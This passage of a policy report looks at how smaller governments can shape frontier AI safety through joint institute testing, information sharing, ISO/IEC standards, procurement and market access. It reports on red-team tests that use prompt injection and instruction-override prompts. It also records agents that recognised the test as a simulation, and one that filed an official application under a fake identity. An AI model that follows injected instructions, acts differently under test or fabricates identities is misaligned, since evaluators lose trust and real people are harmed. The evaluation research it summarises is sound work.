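For that exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages. The prompts were attempts to get a model to help with violent or non-violent crime, reveal private information, infringe intellectual property or override its instructions. Singapore ran them all, an AI judge marked each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language checked the marks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other 73.7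 percent. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, except on privacy, where they were weaker in English.

The AI judge was less reliable than the headline figures suggest. It disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 percent in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. The most common disagreement arose when the model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model advised the user to consult a lawyer but also explained the requirements for the sample, and the human reviewer marked the answer as unacceptable. A government that relied on automated marking alone would think such a model safer than it is.

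Canada's reviewers found a different kind of error in a prompt meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Even an accurately translated test can make no sense under local law.

The two models' scores in Swahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, so the choice between them could matter a great deal to a Kenyan ministry. But Vij and colleagues did not say which model got which score, so an official cannot tell from the report which one to buy.

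The Network's third exercise, published at a meeting in Vancouver, tested agents. An agent might have to post a batch of messages, one of which contained a password, or read a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 percent. These rates are far below those of the second exercise, but they probably overstate the danger, because in some tasks an agent also failed if it could not get its tools to work. Agents failed about 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English. Some agents also identified the setting as a simulation. One created a fake identity and submitted an official application with it, while describing the task as an exercise.

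Marking was harder too. The two AI judges disagreed with humans on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

Two members ran their own experiments. South Korea varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, and found no significant effect on safety. France simplified the judge's prompt by removing the step of working out whether each task was malicious, since the testers already knew.

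By the test in the opening section, these exercises gave governments new knowledge, but mostly about testing. The reports name only models that anyone could download, and no developer had to do anything differently. A government that joins can expect trained staff and better methods, but should not count on advance knowledge of the next frontier model.

### What institutes share and what they hold back

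Institutes are least likely to pass on advance knowledge. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for these two institutes, the best informed, to decide what to tell the rest of the Network. They would withhold information that might contain a company's secrets, or that could, if leaked, help somebody build more capable models or threaten national security. They would share other useful information, and decide case by case when unsure.

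| Default | Information |
|---|---|
| Share with the whole Network | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Unfinished research; test results after a model's release; forecasts of risks and capabilities; detailed test methods |
| Hold back, or share only with close allies | Test results before release; access to unreleased models; companies' reports of cyber incidents; model weights and other trade secrets |

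Suppose the British institute finds, two weeks before a model's release, that the model can break into a common type of hospital network. Under this proposal, the institute would already have given Kenya its testing software. But it would not tell Kenya the result before release, because doing so might lead the developer to stop cooperating, and a leak might help attackers. After release it might share the result, but perhaps not the prompts that produced it. Kenya's hospitals would need to patch their systems but would get no warning before release.

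The caution is understandable while institutes depend on developers' goodwill, but it goes further than necessary. An institute could tell other governments which kind of system to patch without naming the model or describing the attack. The members could agree on the wording of these warnings in advance and clear it with developers when they negotiate access.

UK AISI reports that Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and methods. The Canadian institute would still withhold test questions on cyber attacks and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as details of how testers got round a model's safeguards. Publishing this material could enable misuse, and a developer might also train a model on the published questions, which would make its later scores meaningless.

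Sharing too much has a less obvious drawback. Thurnherr warns that institutes that never duplicate each other's work may all come to rely on the same flawed method. In the first joint test, the teams found their errors only because three of them had done the same work separately.

The proposal also assumes that Britain and the United States have privileged access to developers. Thurnherr recognised that this might not last, and in September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute. Britain cannot share findings with other members about models it is not allowed to examine.

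### Agreements between two countries

Institutes worked in pairs before the Network existed. The United States and Britain signed a memorandum on close collaboration in April 2024, and by November Britain also had partnerships with Canada and France, according to CSIS. Two governments can agree on confidentiality more easily than ten, so a pair can handle material that would be too sensitive for the whole Network.

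A pair of institutes can also design a more careful test. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) examined whether agents leak data during routine office work such as taking on a new employee. They used only 12 tasks, compared with 156 per language in the Network's exercise, but aimed for tools and surroundings closer to those of a real workplace. Their test is less useful for comparing languages, but probably more useful to a company that is about to give an agent access to its personnel files.

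Countries outside the Network can also take this route. Norway, which is not a member, issued a joint statement with Britain on 12 November 2026. How much such a statement helps the smaller partner depends on the working arrangements behind it. Norway would gain most if its staff could sit with British testers during an evaluation and see unpublished results. Even then, Britain could share only what its agreements with developers allow.

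### Regional networks and shared institutes

Neighbouring countries can also pool their testers. *Safer together* suggests the EU as a model, since its AI Office represents countries that have no institute of their own. Southeast Asian governments are pursuing a similar arrangement through the ASEAN AI Safety Network, while a shared African institute has only been proposed. Neither region has a law like the EU's AI Act, so a regional body there would have to rely on developers' cooperation or test models that anyone can download.

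The savings could be large. If ten governments shared a team of ten specialists on the British pay scale, each would pay at most £145,000 a year in salaries, before computing and other expenses. Most ministries could afford that, but it would be harder to agree on where the staff would work and whose problems they would work on first.

*Safer together* compares three ways to run the Network's secretariat, and a regional body faces the same choice. If the office rotates between members, each gets a turn at setting the agenda, but experienced staff leave every time it moves. A permanent office in one country keeps its staff, though the other members may come to see it as the host's institute. An existing international organisation can offer legitimacy and a funding formula, such as contributions in proportion to GDP, but it tends to act slowly. A permanent office with a rotating chair to set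 priorities seems best for testing, because much of the skill lies in a few people's experience.

Singapore is the natural technical partner for other countries in Southeast Asia. It is the only ASEAN country in the Network and has led or co-led all three joint tests, two of which it ran on Moonshot, free software for testing models. An obvious first project would be to test safeguards in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. The Network's two safety exercises covered Malay but none of these three, so the region's governments still know little about how well safeguards work in languages that hundreds of millions of their citizens use.

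An African institute would have skilled people to recruit. Adan and colleagues examined twelve AI evaluation projects concerning Africa, most of them led from the continent. One, AfroBench, covers 64 African languages. Another, by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors, which suggests that some useful work does not need a large data centre.

Steady funding is scarcer. All twelve projects ran on resources with an end date, and one, IrokoBench, had to combine five short-term sources. Several used free computing credits from AI or cloud companies, which can decline to renew them. Adan and colleagues distinguish such credits from foundation grants, which leave the researchers in control for as long as the money lasts. The founders of an African institute should therefore secure several years of salaries and computing before they announce a research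 programme.

### Do the better-resourced members decide everything?

Critics of joint testing argue that richer partners choose the questions and methods while poorer ones supply labour. Adan and colleagues tested this by recording what each member did in each of the three exercises. They distinguished control over a test's design, including how to score it, from control over the computing and model access needed to run it.

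The record partly supports the critics. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and Britain did so three times, and the United States and Japan once each. Australia ran its own tests in two exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU in one. Canada and Kenya have no recorded test runs.

Kenya's role grew. In the second exercise, its staff reviewed answers in Swahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools the tasks needed. France's was the only other non-lead institute to contribute new tasks. But the lead institute ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. The AI judges were less reliable in Swahili than in most of the other languages, and the reviewers most likely to notice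 those errors had little control over the judges.

National wealth does not explain the pattern well, since Canada is rich and its role was close to Kenya's. Singapore led every exercise without a frontier developer, mainly because it had built a platform and had the staff to run it. Adan and colleagues worked only from published reports, so they cannot tell whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models but could not, or preferred to concentrate on languages. Some work missing from the reports may have been done but not recorded.

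Participants other than the leads also helped shape the tests. Canada asked the Network to take local law and culture into account, and in the third exercise some institutes adapted names and settings as well as translating the words, though not consistently. Kenya's staff chose kinds of fraud to include in its tasks. These contributions did not, however, give Kenya the means to continue the work after the exercise ended.

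Adan and colleagues propose conditions that would change this. Each participant would lead at least one category of tasks, including the scoring, and would have direct access to the models and computing. The partners would write down how long access lasts, check the AI judges separately in each language, and let everyone publish separately and keep using the tasks and tools. In the third exercise, Kenya partly met some of these conditions, but there is no record that it had its own computing or model access.

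Kenya can repeat the second exercise without asking Singapore, provided it has the computing and the staff time, because Vij and colleagues put the prompts and scoring measures on Moonshot for anyone to use, and both models were open-weight. The right to continue is therefore less of a problem for this exercise than Adan and colleagues suggest.

A small member that can secure only one condition should ask to keep the test tasks and run them itself, so that it can test each new model without waiting for the next joint exercise. Kenya could start with its own ten fraud tasks. Running each task five times in English and five times in Swahili on each of two models would produce 200 results, few enough for two Swahili speakers to mark by hand instead of relying on an AI judge.

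## Taking part in technical standards

In the Network's first joint test, three institutes got different scores from the same model because they had chosen different prompts and settings. A technical standard is an agreed and usually voluntary document on how to build, manage or test something. It can specify which prompts and settings to use, for companies as well as public testers. The main international committee for AI standards gives each country one vote, so Kenya's vote counts as much as the United States'.

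### Who writes AI standards

That committee is SC 42, the subcommittee on AI within JTC 1. JTC 1 is the joint committee on information technology run by two Geneva bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). SC 42 first met in Beijing in 2018. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as its secretariat and Wael Diab as its chair until the end of 2027.

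The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Participating members must vote and contribute to meetings, while observers may comment and attend. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) counts 49 participating members and 26 observers, up from 37 and 23 in Diab's *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (2023). Developing countries make up at least a third of the members.

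Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, under the regional standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Its members are European national standards bodies, including some from outside the EU, such as Britain's and Norway's. Other countries can influence its work mainly through SC 42, which has a group that coordinates with JTC 21. The two committees plan to vote jointly on a specification for AI in equipment whose failure could injure people.

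The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also writes AI standards. Several cover machine learning in telephone networks, and one covers the quality of medical software. ITU's security group may become more relevant to frontier models. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, an ITU report, lists new work on AI security for discussion in December 2025 and a 2026 workshop on digital identity, including for AI agents. Investigators would need some form of agent identity to find out whose agent broke into a server.

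### Safety standards and quality management

SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI standards, had published 40 documents by September 2025 and was working on 61 more. Many of them would help a hospital or insurer manage its AI projects, but only a few deal with dangers from the most capable models.

| Document | Subject | Status | Bearing on frontier-model safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Published 2023 | Indirect: covers procedures, not model behaviour |
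| 42005 and 42006 | Impact assessments; requirements for auditors | Published 2025 | Indirect |
| 5259 series | Quality of data | Several parts published | Slight |
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published 2025 | General background |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Registered as a project in April 2025 | Direct |
| TS 42119-8 | Testing text systems built on generative AI | Approved project | Direct |
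| TS 25568 | Addressing risks in generative AI | Approved project | Direct |
| 24970 | Logging events in AI systems | Scope revised in October 2024 | Useful for investigating incidents |

The specification on red teaming, a form of adversarial testing, will cover how to identify risks, choose lines of attack and plan the exercise, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. Incident reporting is another new topic for SC 42.

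Auditors who certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001 check whether it has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and kept records. A company could pass and still release a model that explains how to make a toxin, so certification does not show that its models are safe.

The business plan's list of new topics includes nothing on when a developer should hold a model back. One working group's roadmap mentions a "potential AGI related topic" (AGI is AI that can match people at most mental work), but schedules it for five or more years from now.

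### From proposal to publication

The ISO/IEC Directives (2026) set out the drafting procedure. The current edition took effect on 5 October 2026 and replaced separate rules for JTC 1, according to ISO (2026). Suppose Kenya's standards body, as a participating member of SC 42, wants an international standard on testing whether a model's safeguards hold in several languages.

Kenya would submit a form with a draft, or at least an outline, and nominate a project leader. Participating members then have 12 weeks to vote, though the chair can shorten this to eight. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least five members must both vote yes and promise experts. Kenya can be one of the five, so it should find four partners before submitting. If it wins the vote but lacks experts, it can ask for a further four-week ballot to find them. If the idea is too vague for a proposal, the committee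 can study it as a preliminary item for up to 24 months.

The experts then write the draft in a working group. A country probably has the most influence at this stage, since it is easier to suggest a sentence in a meeting than to change one through a ballot two years later. Kenya could also offer a project editor, an optional post under the new rules. The editor has to follow the group's instructions and set aside any national position, but will know the text better than almost anyone else.

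When the group agrees on a draft, the committee circulates it for eight to 16 weeks of comment. Observers can comment too. A Thai observer, for example, might object that the draft allows machine translation of test questions. The committee has to respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which a single determined opponent cannot block. The Directives define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned.

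The next version goes to every national body in ISO and IEC, including those that never joined SC 42, for a 12-week vote. If it passes and needs no technical changes, ISO and IEC publish it. Otherwise the committee usually prepares a final draft for a six-week vote, after which nobody can change the technical content.

The consultation and voting periods alone take at least 34 weeks for a draft that goes through all of these steps. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that does not reach the final vote within 36 months, though the deadline can be extended once by up to a year.

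### The voting rule

The same rule applies to the 12-week vote and the final vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

Suppose 30 participating members vote on Kenya's draft, 21 for and 9 against, and no other country votes. The draft meets the two-thirds test with 70 percent support, but it fails because 30 percent of the votes are negative.

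A few votes could change that result. If six observers or non-members also voted yes, the nine negative votes would be a quarter of the 36 cast, and the draft would pass. It would also pass if two of the nine opponents had sent no technical comments, because their votes would not count and the tally would be 21 to seven. So a country with no staff to attend meetings can still affect the outcome by reading the draft and voting.

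The committee could also publish the text as a Technical Specification (the "TS" in the table), a type of document for subjects still under development. That requires only the two-thirds majority, so a vote of 21 to nine would be enough.

Blocking a standard takes fewer votes than passing one. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 voted and nobody else did, 13 negative votes would stop a draft. When several ISO committees run a project together, ISO now counts the participating members of all those committees, with one vote per country. A country that belongs to only one of the committees can vote as a participating member, but a blocking group may need more votes.

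### How a voluntary standard gains force

ISO and IEC cannot make companies follow their standards. Companies follow them when something they want depends on it, such as legal certainty, a contract or a certificate.

Legislation can give companies legal certainty if they follow a standard. Under the EU's AI Act, if the European Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the legal duties that the standard covers. A company may choose another method but then has to show that it is good enough, so a small firm without lawyers will usually choose the standard.

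In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act's rules on high-risk systems by April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline. Its draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first of the set to go out for public comment, in October 2025. At the end of that year the Commission had still not cited any of the standards in the Official Journal, so no company could use them to claim the presumption of conformity. Even the complete set would not cover how a frontier developer should test a general-purpose model, because the request concerned high-risk systems. The Code of Practice covers this for the companies that sign it.

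A government can also write a standard into its purchasing contracts, which the next section covers. Other customers can encourage certification too. A bank, for example, may prefer a supplier certified to ISO/IEC 42001, and a government can help by accrediting the auditors who issue the certificates. Practitioners cited by Schwab and colleagues expect voluntary commitments to become shared standards and market expectations in this way, and to work much like regulation.

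Trade rules give governments a reason to use international standards rather than write their own. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments should generally base product rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country whose testing rule follows an ISO/IEC standard can more easily defend the rule against charges of protecting local firms. But the agreement covers goods, and it is doubtful how far it applies to a model that customers rent over the internet.

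Part of the test in the opening section is whether something changes what a developer must do. A published standard does so only when a law or contract requires the developer to follow it, or when following it satisfies a legal duty that the developer would otherwise struggle to meet.

### What participation costs and who turns up

National bodies already pay dues to ISO and IEC, so the extra cost of joining SC 42 is mainly experts' time and travel. Two specialists who each spent a fifth of their time on standards would cost at most £58,000 a year on the British institute's pay scale. Sending one of them to the full committee's two meetings a year, at £3,000 a trip, would raise this to £64,000 a year, or just under £200,000 over a three-year project. About half of the roughly 250 people at these meetings join online, so a country could skip the travel, but its expert would miss the informal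 conversations where delegates often settle disagreements.

Running a committee's secretariat costs much more, because the national body must supply administrative and technical staff for years. A small country would do better to offer a project editor for one document.

If a participating member fails to vote on a required ballot, or misses two meetings in a row and has no expert in the working groups, ISO or IEC sends a reminder and can reduce it to observer status. It can become a participating member again after 12 months. A ministry with only one specialist might sensibly begin as an observer, comment on one or two drafts that affect it, and vote on the final versions.

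Fewer countries are active than are listed as members. Singapore's government expected more than 35 national bodies at the April 2026 meeting, compared with 75 members the previous September. But countries with few AI laws do take part. South Africa and Peru both attended the parent committee's meeting in São Paulo in May 2026, Peru as an observer. At that meeting, the committee also began an online survey on future work (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). The survey lets national bodies suggest a topic at almost no cost.

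### Singapore's proposal on testing

Singapore built testing tools for its own companies before it proposed an international standard. Its AI Verify toolkit and its starter kit for testing applications gave its experts a method to propose, and a government sandbox let companies try testing with outside specialists. In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the country's digital regulator, IMDA, and its enterprise agency, EnterpriseSG, presented the proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, as the first international standard of its kind for generative AI.

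The proposal covers systems that take text and produce text, such as chatbots and programs that summarise documents or write code. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page on which the British body invited public comments, explains that the document is needed because testers use inconsistent methods, so buyers cannot easily compare results, and because companies that develop models have asked for a common approach. The document would explain how to combine red teaming with benchmarks, how to interpret and record the results, and the limitations of each method. The proposal cites the Network's first two joint exercises and Singapore's Moonshot software as examples of existing practice.

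Singapore limited the document's scope in ways that make agreement easier. The document defines red teaming as attacks through prompts, so it leaves out techniques such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data. It would also set no minimum number of prompts. The narrower scope excludes some of what worries governments most. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents did their damage by using software tools, and a test of text answers would probably not have revealed that behaviour.

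The project began on 12 September 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*. ISO lists it as an approved project with a draft from the working group. SC 42 has agreed to develop the document but has not yet adopted its contents. It is planned as a Technical Specification rather than a full International Standard, a distinction missing from Singapore's announcement. If the 36-month limit runs from the start date, the draft must reach its approval vote by September 2028.

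In its September 2025 roadmap, the committee had reserved the number 42119-8 for a different document, on systems that continue to learn after release, which it placed at least five years away. This suggests that a country willing to supply a draft and people can get a document started before work the committee had already planned.

Singapore also hosted the April 2026 meeting, the first in Southeast Asia. Alongside it, the government and ANSI trained officials from the region in AI standards, and ISO ran a workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries. Singapore leads the AI work in ASEAN's group on digital trade standards, so some of those officials may later help Singapore win votes, or may adopt the finished document in their own countries. A country with less money could copy a smaller part of this effort, such as contributing real examples of AI in use. Singapore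 sent some to a technical report that SC 42 maintains, which already contains more than 185 cases. A health ministry could write up a few of its own in a week or two.

### Slow drafting, large firms and weak tests

By the time a committee finishes a standard, companies may have replaced the models it was written for. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) allowed 36 months for an amendment that adds concepts specific to generative AI to its framework for machine-learning systems. Publication is due in October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT made the technology widely known. The committee also extended the deadline for a classification of AI methods by nine months, to April 2027, over Britain's objection (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). At the pace the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 200-fold during a 36-month project.

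A committee can reduce this problem by standardising the method but not the test questions or pass marks, as Singapore proposes. The method may stay useful while testers replace the questions every few months. But two laboratories could follow the same document and still get different scores, as the Network's members did. The standard should at least require testers to record their prompts, settings and marking rules, so that others can find out why the scores differ.

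When the market urgently needs a document, a committee can issue one faster as a Publicly Available Specification, which requires only a simple majority of participating members in an eight-week ballot. The committee can use text that an outside organisation has already published. A member of the Network could therefore ask SC 42 to adopt the Network's guidance on automated evaluations, instead of waiting for a new group to write something similar.

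The influence of large firms is harder to measure. They can pay employees to attend every working group, and a multinational may have staff in several national delegations. The business plan counts more than 800 experts but does not break them down by employer. Voting by country limits companies' influence at the end of the process, and the right to a response makes it harder for a committee to ignore a small member, but a country must read the draft to benefit from either.

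Keeping the firms out would also be a mistake, because they know the most about how frontier models work. They may want common test methods because they need credible results, or because they prefer tests they already pass. A national body can guard against the second motive by putting university researchers and public testers on the domestic committee that decides its vote. The Directives already make national bodies responsible for taking all relevant interests into account.

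The most serious objection is that the science behind many tests is weak, and a committee cannot make a poor test valid by agreeing on it. A standard that allowed AI judges like those in the Network's joint tests to be used without human checks would spread their errors to every company that used the standard. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) adds that standards procedures are hard to apply to questions of value, such as fairness, on which legal systems differ. It cites an Oxford Martin School study that calls for the traditional standards organisations to change their focus.

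Supporters of early standards can reply that shared methods make results comparable, which helps scientists find out which tests work. The rules also let committees revise Technical Specifications as the evidence improves and publish competing ones on the same subject, as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard.

This reply is convincing for documents that testers use voluntarily, but less so once a law protects companies that follow them. A company could then pass a weak test and claim to have met its duty, and the regulator would find it harder to ask for more. A government can avoid this by using a new testing standard in its own institute first, and citing it in law only after separate teams have followed it and reached similar results.

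## Purchasing rules, market access and supply chains

A technical standard changes what developers do once a law or contract requires them to follow it. A foreign developer will accept a small country's requirements only if the country controls something the developer wants. This could be the government's business, permission to sell to everyone else in the country, or an input that the AI industry needs, such as chips, electricity or a site for a data centre.

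A government can agree to buy from a developer, admit it to the market or supply it only if the developer first meets a condition, such as handing over test results. The developer will probably accept if it would lose more by refusing than by complying. The government also has to be able to manage if the developer refuses, which is hard for a ministry whose staff already depend on one company's model.

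### What the state buys

Japan's 2026 purchasing guideline requires tests of AI before release and again after major updates. The repeat test matters because the supplier of a model rented over the internet can replace it at any time, after which the earlier results no longer describe the model in use.

A health ministry elsewhere could apply the same two rules when it buys an AI assistant for 20,000 employees. Its tender would list the evidence required: the exact version tested, the prompts and settings, who ran the tests, and how the model performed in the language its staff speak. The local firm that bids probably did not build the model, so it would have to get this evidence from the developer. The ministry would then compare the results with a pass mark it had set beforehand. The contract would define what counts as a major update and require notice of each one. Until the ministry had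 seen new results, it could keep the old version or leave the contract without penalty.

The ministry changes nothing if the developer replies with a safety report it has already published. It needs to ask for tests that the developer would not otherwise have run, such as tests of medical advice in Thai. But its bargaining power is modest. At $30 per employee per month, the contract is worth $7.2 million a year, less than 0.02 percent of a developer's annual revenue of $40 billion, so the developer may decide that a special test is not worth the effort. Ten governments that used the same form would have a better chance, because the developer could answer the questions once and would risk ten contracts by refusing.

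Ministries can require bidders to provide test evidence, give preference to domestic suppliers, or do both in the same tender. Any company can meet the evidence requirement by running the tests. A domestic preference gives local firms extra points, or reserves the contract for them, whatever the tests show. The preference may help local firms grow, but the ministry learns nothing about the model from it. It can also reduce the ministry's influence over foreign developers, because a company that expects to lose has no reason to produce the evidence.

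A local bidder may be reselling an American model under its own name, in which case a preference for local firms changes who profits but not the risks. Under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, members such as the EU, Japan and South Korea generally may not favour domestic firms in the contracts they have opened to one another, but they may set technical requirements that apply equally to all bidders.

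### Joint conditions on market access

A government can reach much more of a developer's business by setting conditions for the whole market. In October 2026, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed in Project Syndicate that countries do this together. According to PYMNTS, they named India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states as candidates. To sell in any of these markets, a developer would have to test its models before deployment and submit to independent audits.

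How much a developer would lose by staying out of the group's market depends on its sales there, which can be roughly estimated from economic output. The group produces a little under 30 percent of world output, and about half of output outside the United States and China. China is excluded because the leading American developers do not sell their models there. If a developer earned half its revenue at home and the rest in other countries in proportion to their output, the group would account for about 25 percent of its revenue. If it earned 70 percent at home, the figure would be about 15 percent. The true share could lie outside this range, because spending on AI does not follow output closely. India, for example, probably has many more users than its share of revenue would suggest.

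The EU produces about three-fifths of the group's output. Without it, the same calculation puts the other five countries' share of the developer's revenue at only 6 to 10 percent, so the proposal depends heavily on European participation. But the EU already has its own rules for the most capable models, and would have to decide whether to add the group's tests to those rules or persuade the other countries to accept its own.

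Suppose the group provides 20 percent of a developer's $40 billion revenue, or $8 billion a year. The developer would readily pay $50 million for tests and audits to keep those sales. Waiting for the results would cost it more. If a new model would raise sales by a fifth, a three-month delay in these markets would lose the developer about $400 million. Complying would still be worthwhile, but the developer would have a strong reason to release the model in the United States first and run the tests while Americans were using it. The group would then get tests before the model entered its own markets, but not before the model's first release. To get tests before the first release, the group would have to refuse any model that the developer had released anywhere without first completing them.

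Italy's dispute with OpenAI in 2023 shows that a country can win changes from a developer by threatening its access to the market. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check for Italian users and a form that let people in the EU object to the use of their data for training. Italy acted alone, but under EU law, so OpenAI had reason to fear that other member states would follow. The changes were also easy to make, and OpenAI would have resisted a demand to delay a new model more strongly.

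This kind of influence may be weakening. Leicht wrote in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* in January 2025 that the size of the European economy had long compelled technology companies to accept the burden of Brussels' rules, but that this had recently started to fail.

The proposed members may not want to use their power either. *Capability club*, from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, finds that most middle powers put innovation first and are not currently interested in joint regulation. Its two examples, Japan and India, are both on LaForge and Orr's list. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at a meeting of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*,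 supports "pro-innovation regulation" and a "pro-growth regulatory environment". The EU, India, Japan and South Korea all belong to Pax Silica. A government could argue that tests promote growth by making AI more trustworthy, but the US would probably cite the statement against that argument.

A united group could stop local companies from buying or reselling untested models, but it could not stop people from downloading open-weight ones. If the group barred an American model that had failed its tests, some users might switch to a Chinese one that nobody had audited.

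### The dispute over the worldwide effect of EU rules

Other countries would not need their own market access conditions if developers responded to the EU's by making their models safer everywhere. The spread of EU rules beyond Europe is known as the Brussels effect. It can happen when companies apply the rules to all their customers or when parliaments elsewhere copy them into law.

Before the AI Act passed, Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) thought a Brussels effect on companies was particularly likely where large American firms sold systems that the Act calls high-risk. Evidence since then is mostly about legislation in other countries. CEPA, a Washington think tank, found two laws in Peru that echo the Act and similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. An International Bar Association analysis, summarised in Digital Watch's *Who gets to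 pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026), finds wider influence, with Chile, Peru, Brazil and El Salvador drawing on the EU's approach. Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) concludes that the Act's influence abroad looks more like "experimentalist governance", in which jurisdictions try their own methods and learn from each other's results, than a Brussels effect.

These studies do not settle whether developers change the models themselves, and Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing answers. In April 2026, Christoph argued that compliance with the AI Act is easier to limit to one market than compliance with the GDPR. To comply with the GDPR, companies had to rebuild how they collected and stored data, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. Under the AI Act, a company can train one model, give European customers full risk assessments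 and disclosures, and give everybody else the minimum. Keeping two sets of paperwork costs little because the model, which is the expensive part, is the same.

Iradukunda argued in October 2025 that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model, not to the products built on it. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the Code will follow it worldwide. Christoph partly agrees, since he makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing risks may eventually require changes to the model itself. But he thinks the EU can shape what companies do only if it specifies those changes early enough.

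Digital Watch reports that Anthropic's two releases of June 2026, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected cyber defenders, used the same underlying model. Anthropic added filters to Fable 5 and lifted some safeguards for Mythos 5 users. A developer can therefore vary at least some protections between customers without training a second model, which weakens Iradukunda's argument about cost. The argument still holds for measures that take effect during training, such as removing dangerous material from the data.

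Italy's case fits Christoph's account, since OpenAI changed the service around the model for Italian and other European users. But the Italian order concerned personal data, so it is weak evidence of how a company would respond to a demand to make a model less able to help with a cyberattack.

To decide the dispute, researchers would have to find out both whether the model is the same everywhere and why it is.

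| What researchers find | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Same model and filters everywhere; signatories of the Code changed them after a duty took effect, and other companies did not | Strong support for Iradukunda |
| Same model and filters everywhere; only the documents differ, and no safeguard changed because of the EU | Support for Christoph |
| Same model, but stricter filters for European customers | Christoph's point extends from paperwork to safeguards |
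| A separate European model, or none offered in Europe | Iradukunda underestimates how far companies will go to divide their markets |

A team could easily check part of this by sending the same 1,000 dangerous requests from accounts in Paris and Nairobi on the same day and comparing the refusal rates. Equal rates would suggest that both cities get the same safeguards, but would not show that the EU caused this, because the company might have added them anyway. To identify the cause, researchers would need to know when and why the company made each change. The AI Office could demand this information from providers, but its powers are too recent to have produced much evidence.

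A third country can benefit whichever of them is right. If the model is the same everywhere, a risk assessment written for EU regulators also describes the model used in Kenya. Kenya could require a copy as a condition of purchase, and the developer would have little reason to object to the cost because it has already written the document.

### What the AI industry needs from the country

Some countries have influence over AI companies without being large markets, because those companies or their suppliers depend on them. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, points out that this influence can far exceed a country's usual diplomatic weight. Her examples include the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines print circuits onto chips. She also notes that Germany and South Korea purify about 69 percent of China's silicon, even though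 China is the largest producer of the raw material.

| What the industry needs | Countries with a strong position | Main limit on using it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that make advanced chips | Netherlands | The machines contain American parts, so Washington also has a say |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use | South Korea, through SK Hynix and Samsung | The American company Micron also makes it, and chip exports are vital to Korea |
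| Manufacture of advanced processors | Taiwan | Taiwan relies on the United States for its security |
| Electricity and data-centre sites | Many, including Kazakhstan and the Gulf states | A developer can usually build somewhere else |

Chips and chipmaking machines are hard to use as bargaining tools for AI safety. The Dutch government could refuse export licences for ASML's machines, but ASML sells to chipmakers, not to AI developers such as OpenAI. A refusal would affect every company that uses their chips, including those with the best safety practices, and it would take effect slowly because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already own.

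Using such power also gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, its best customer. Liu writes that South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers.

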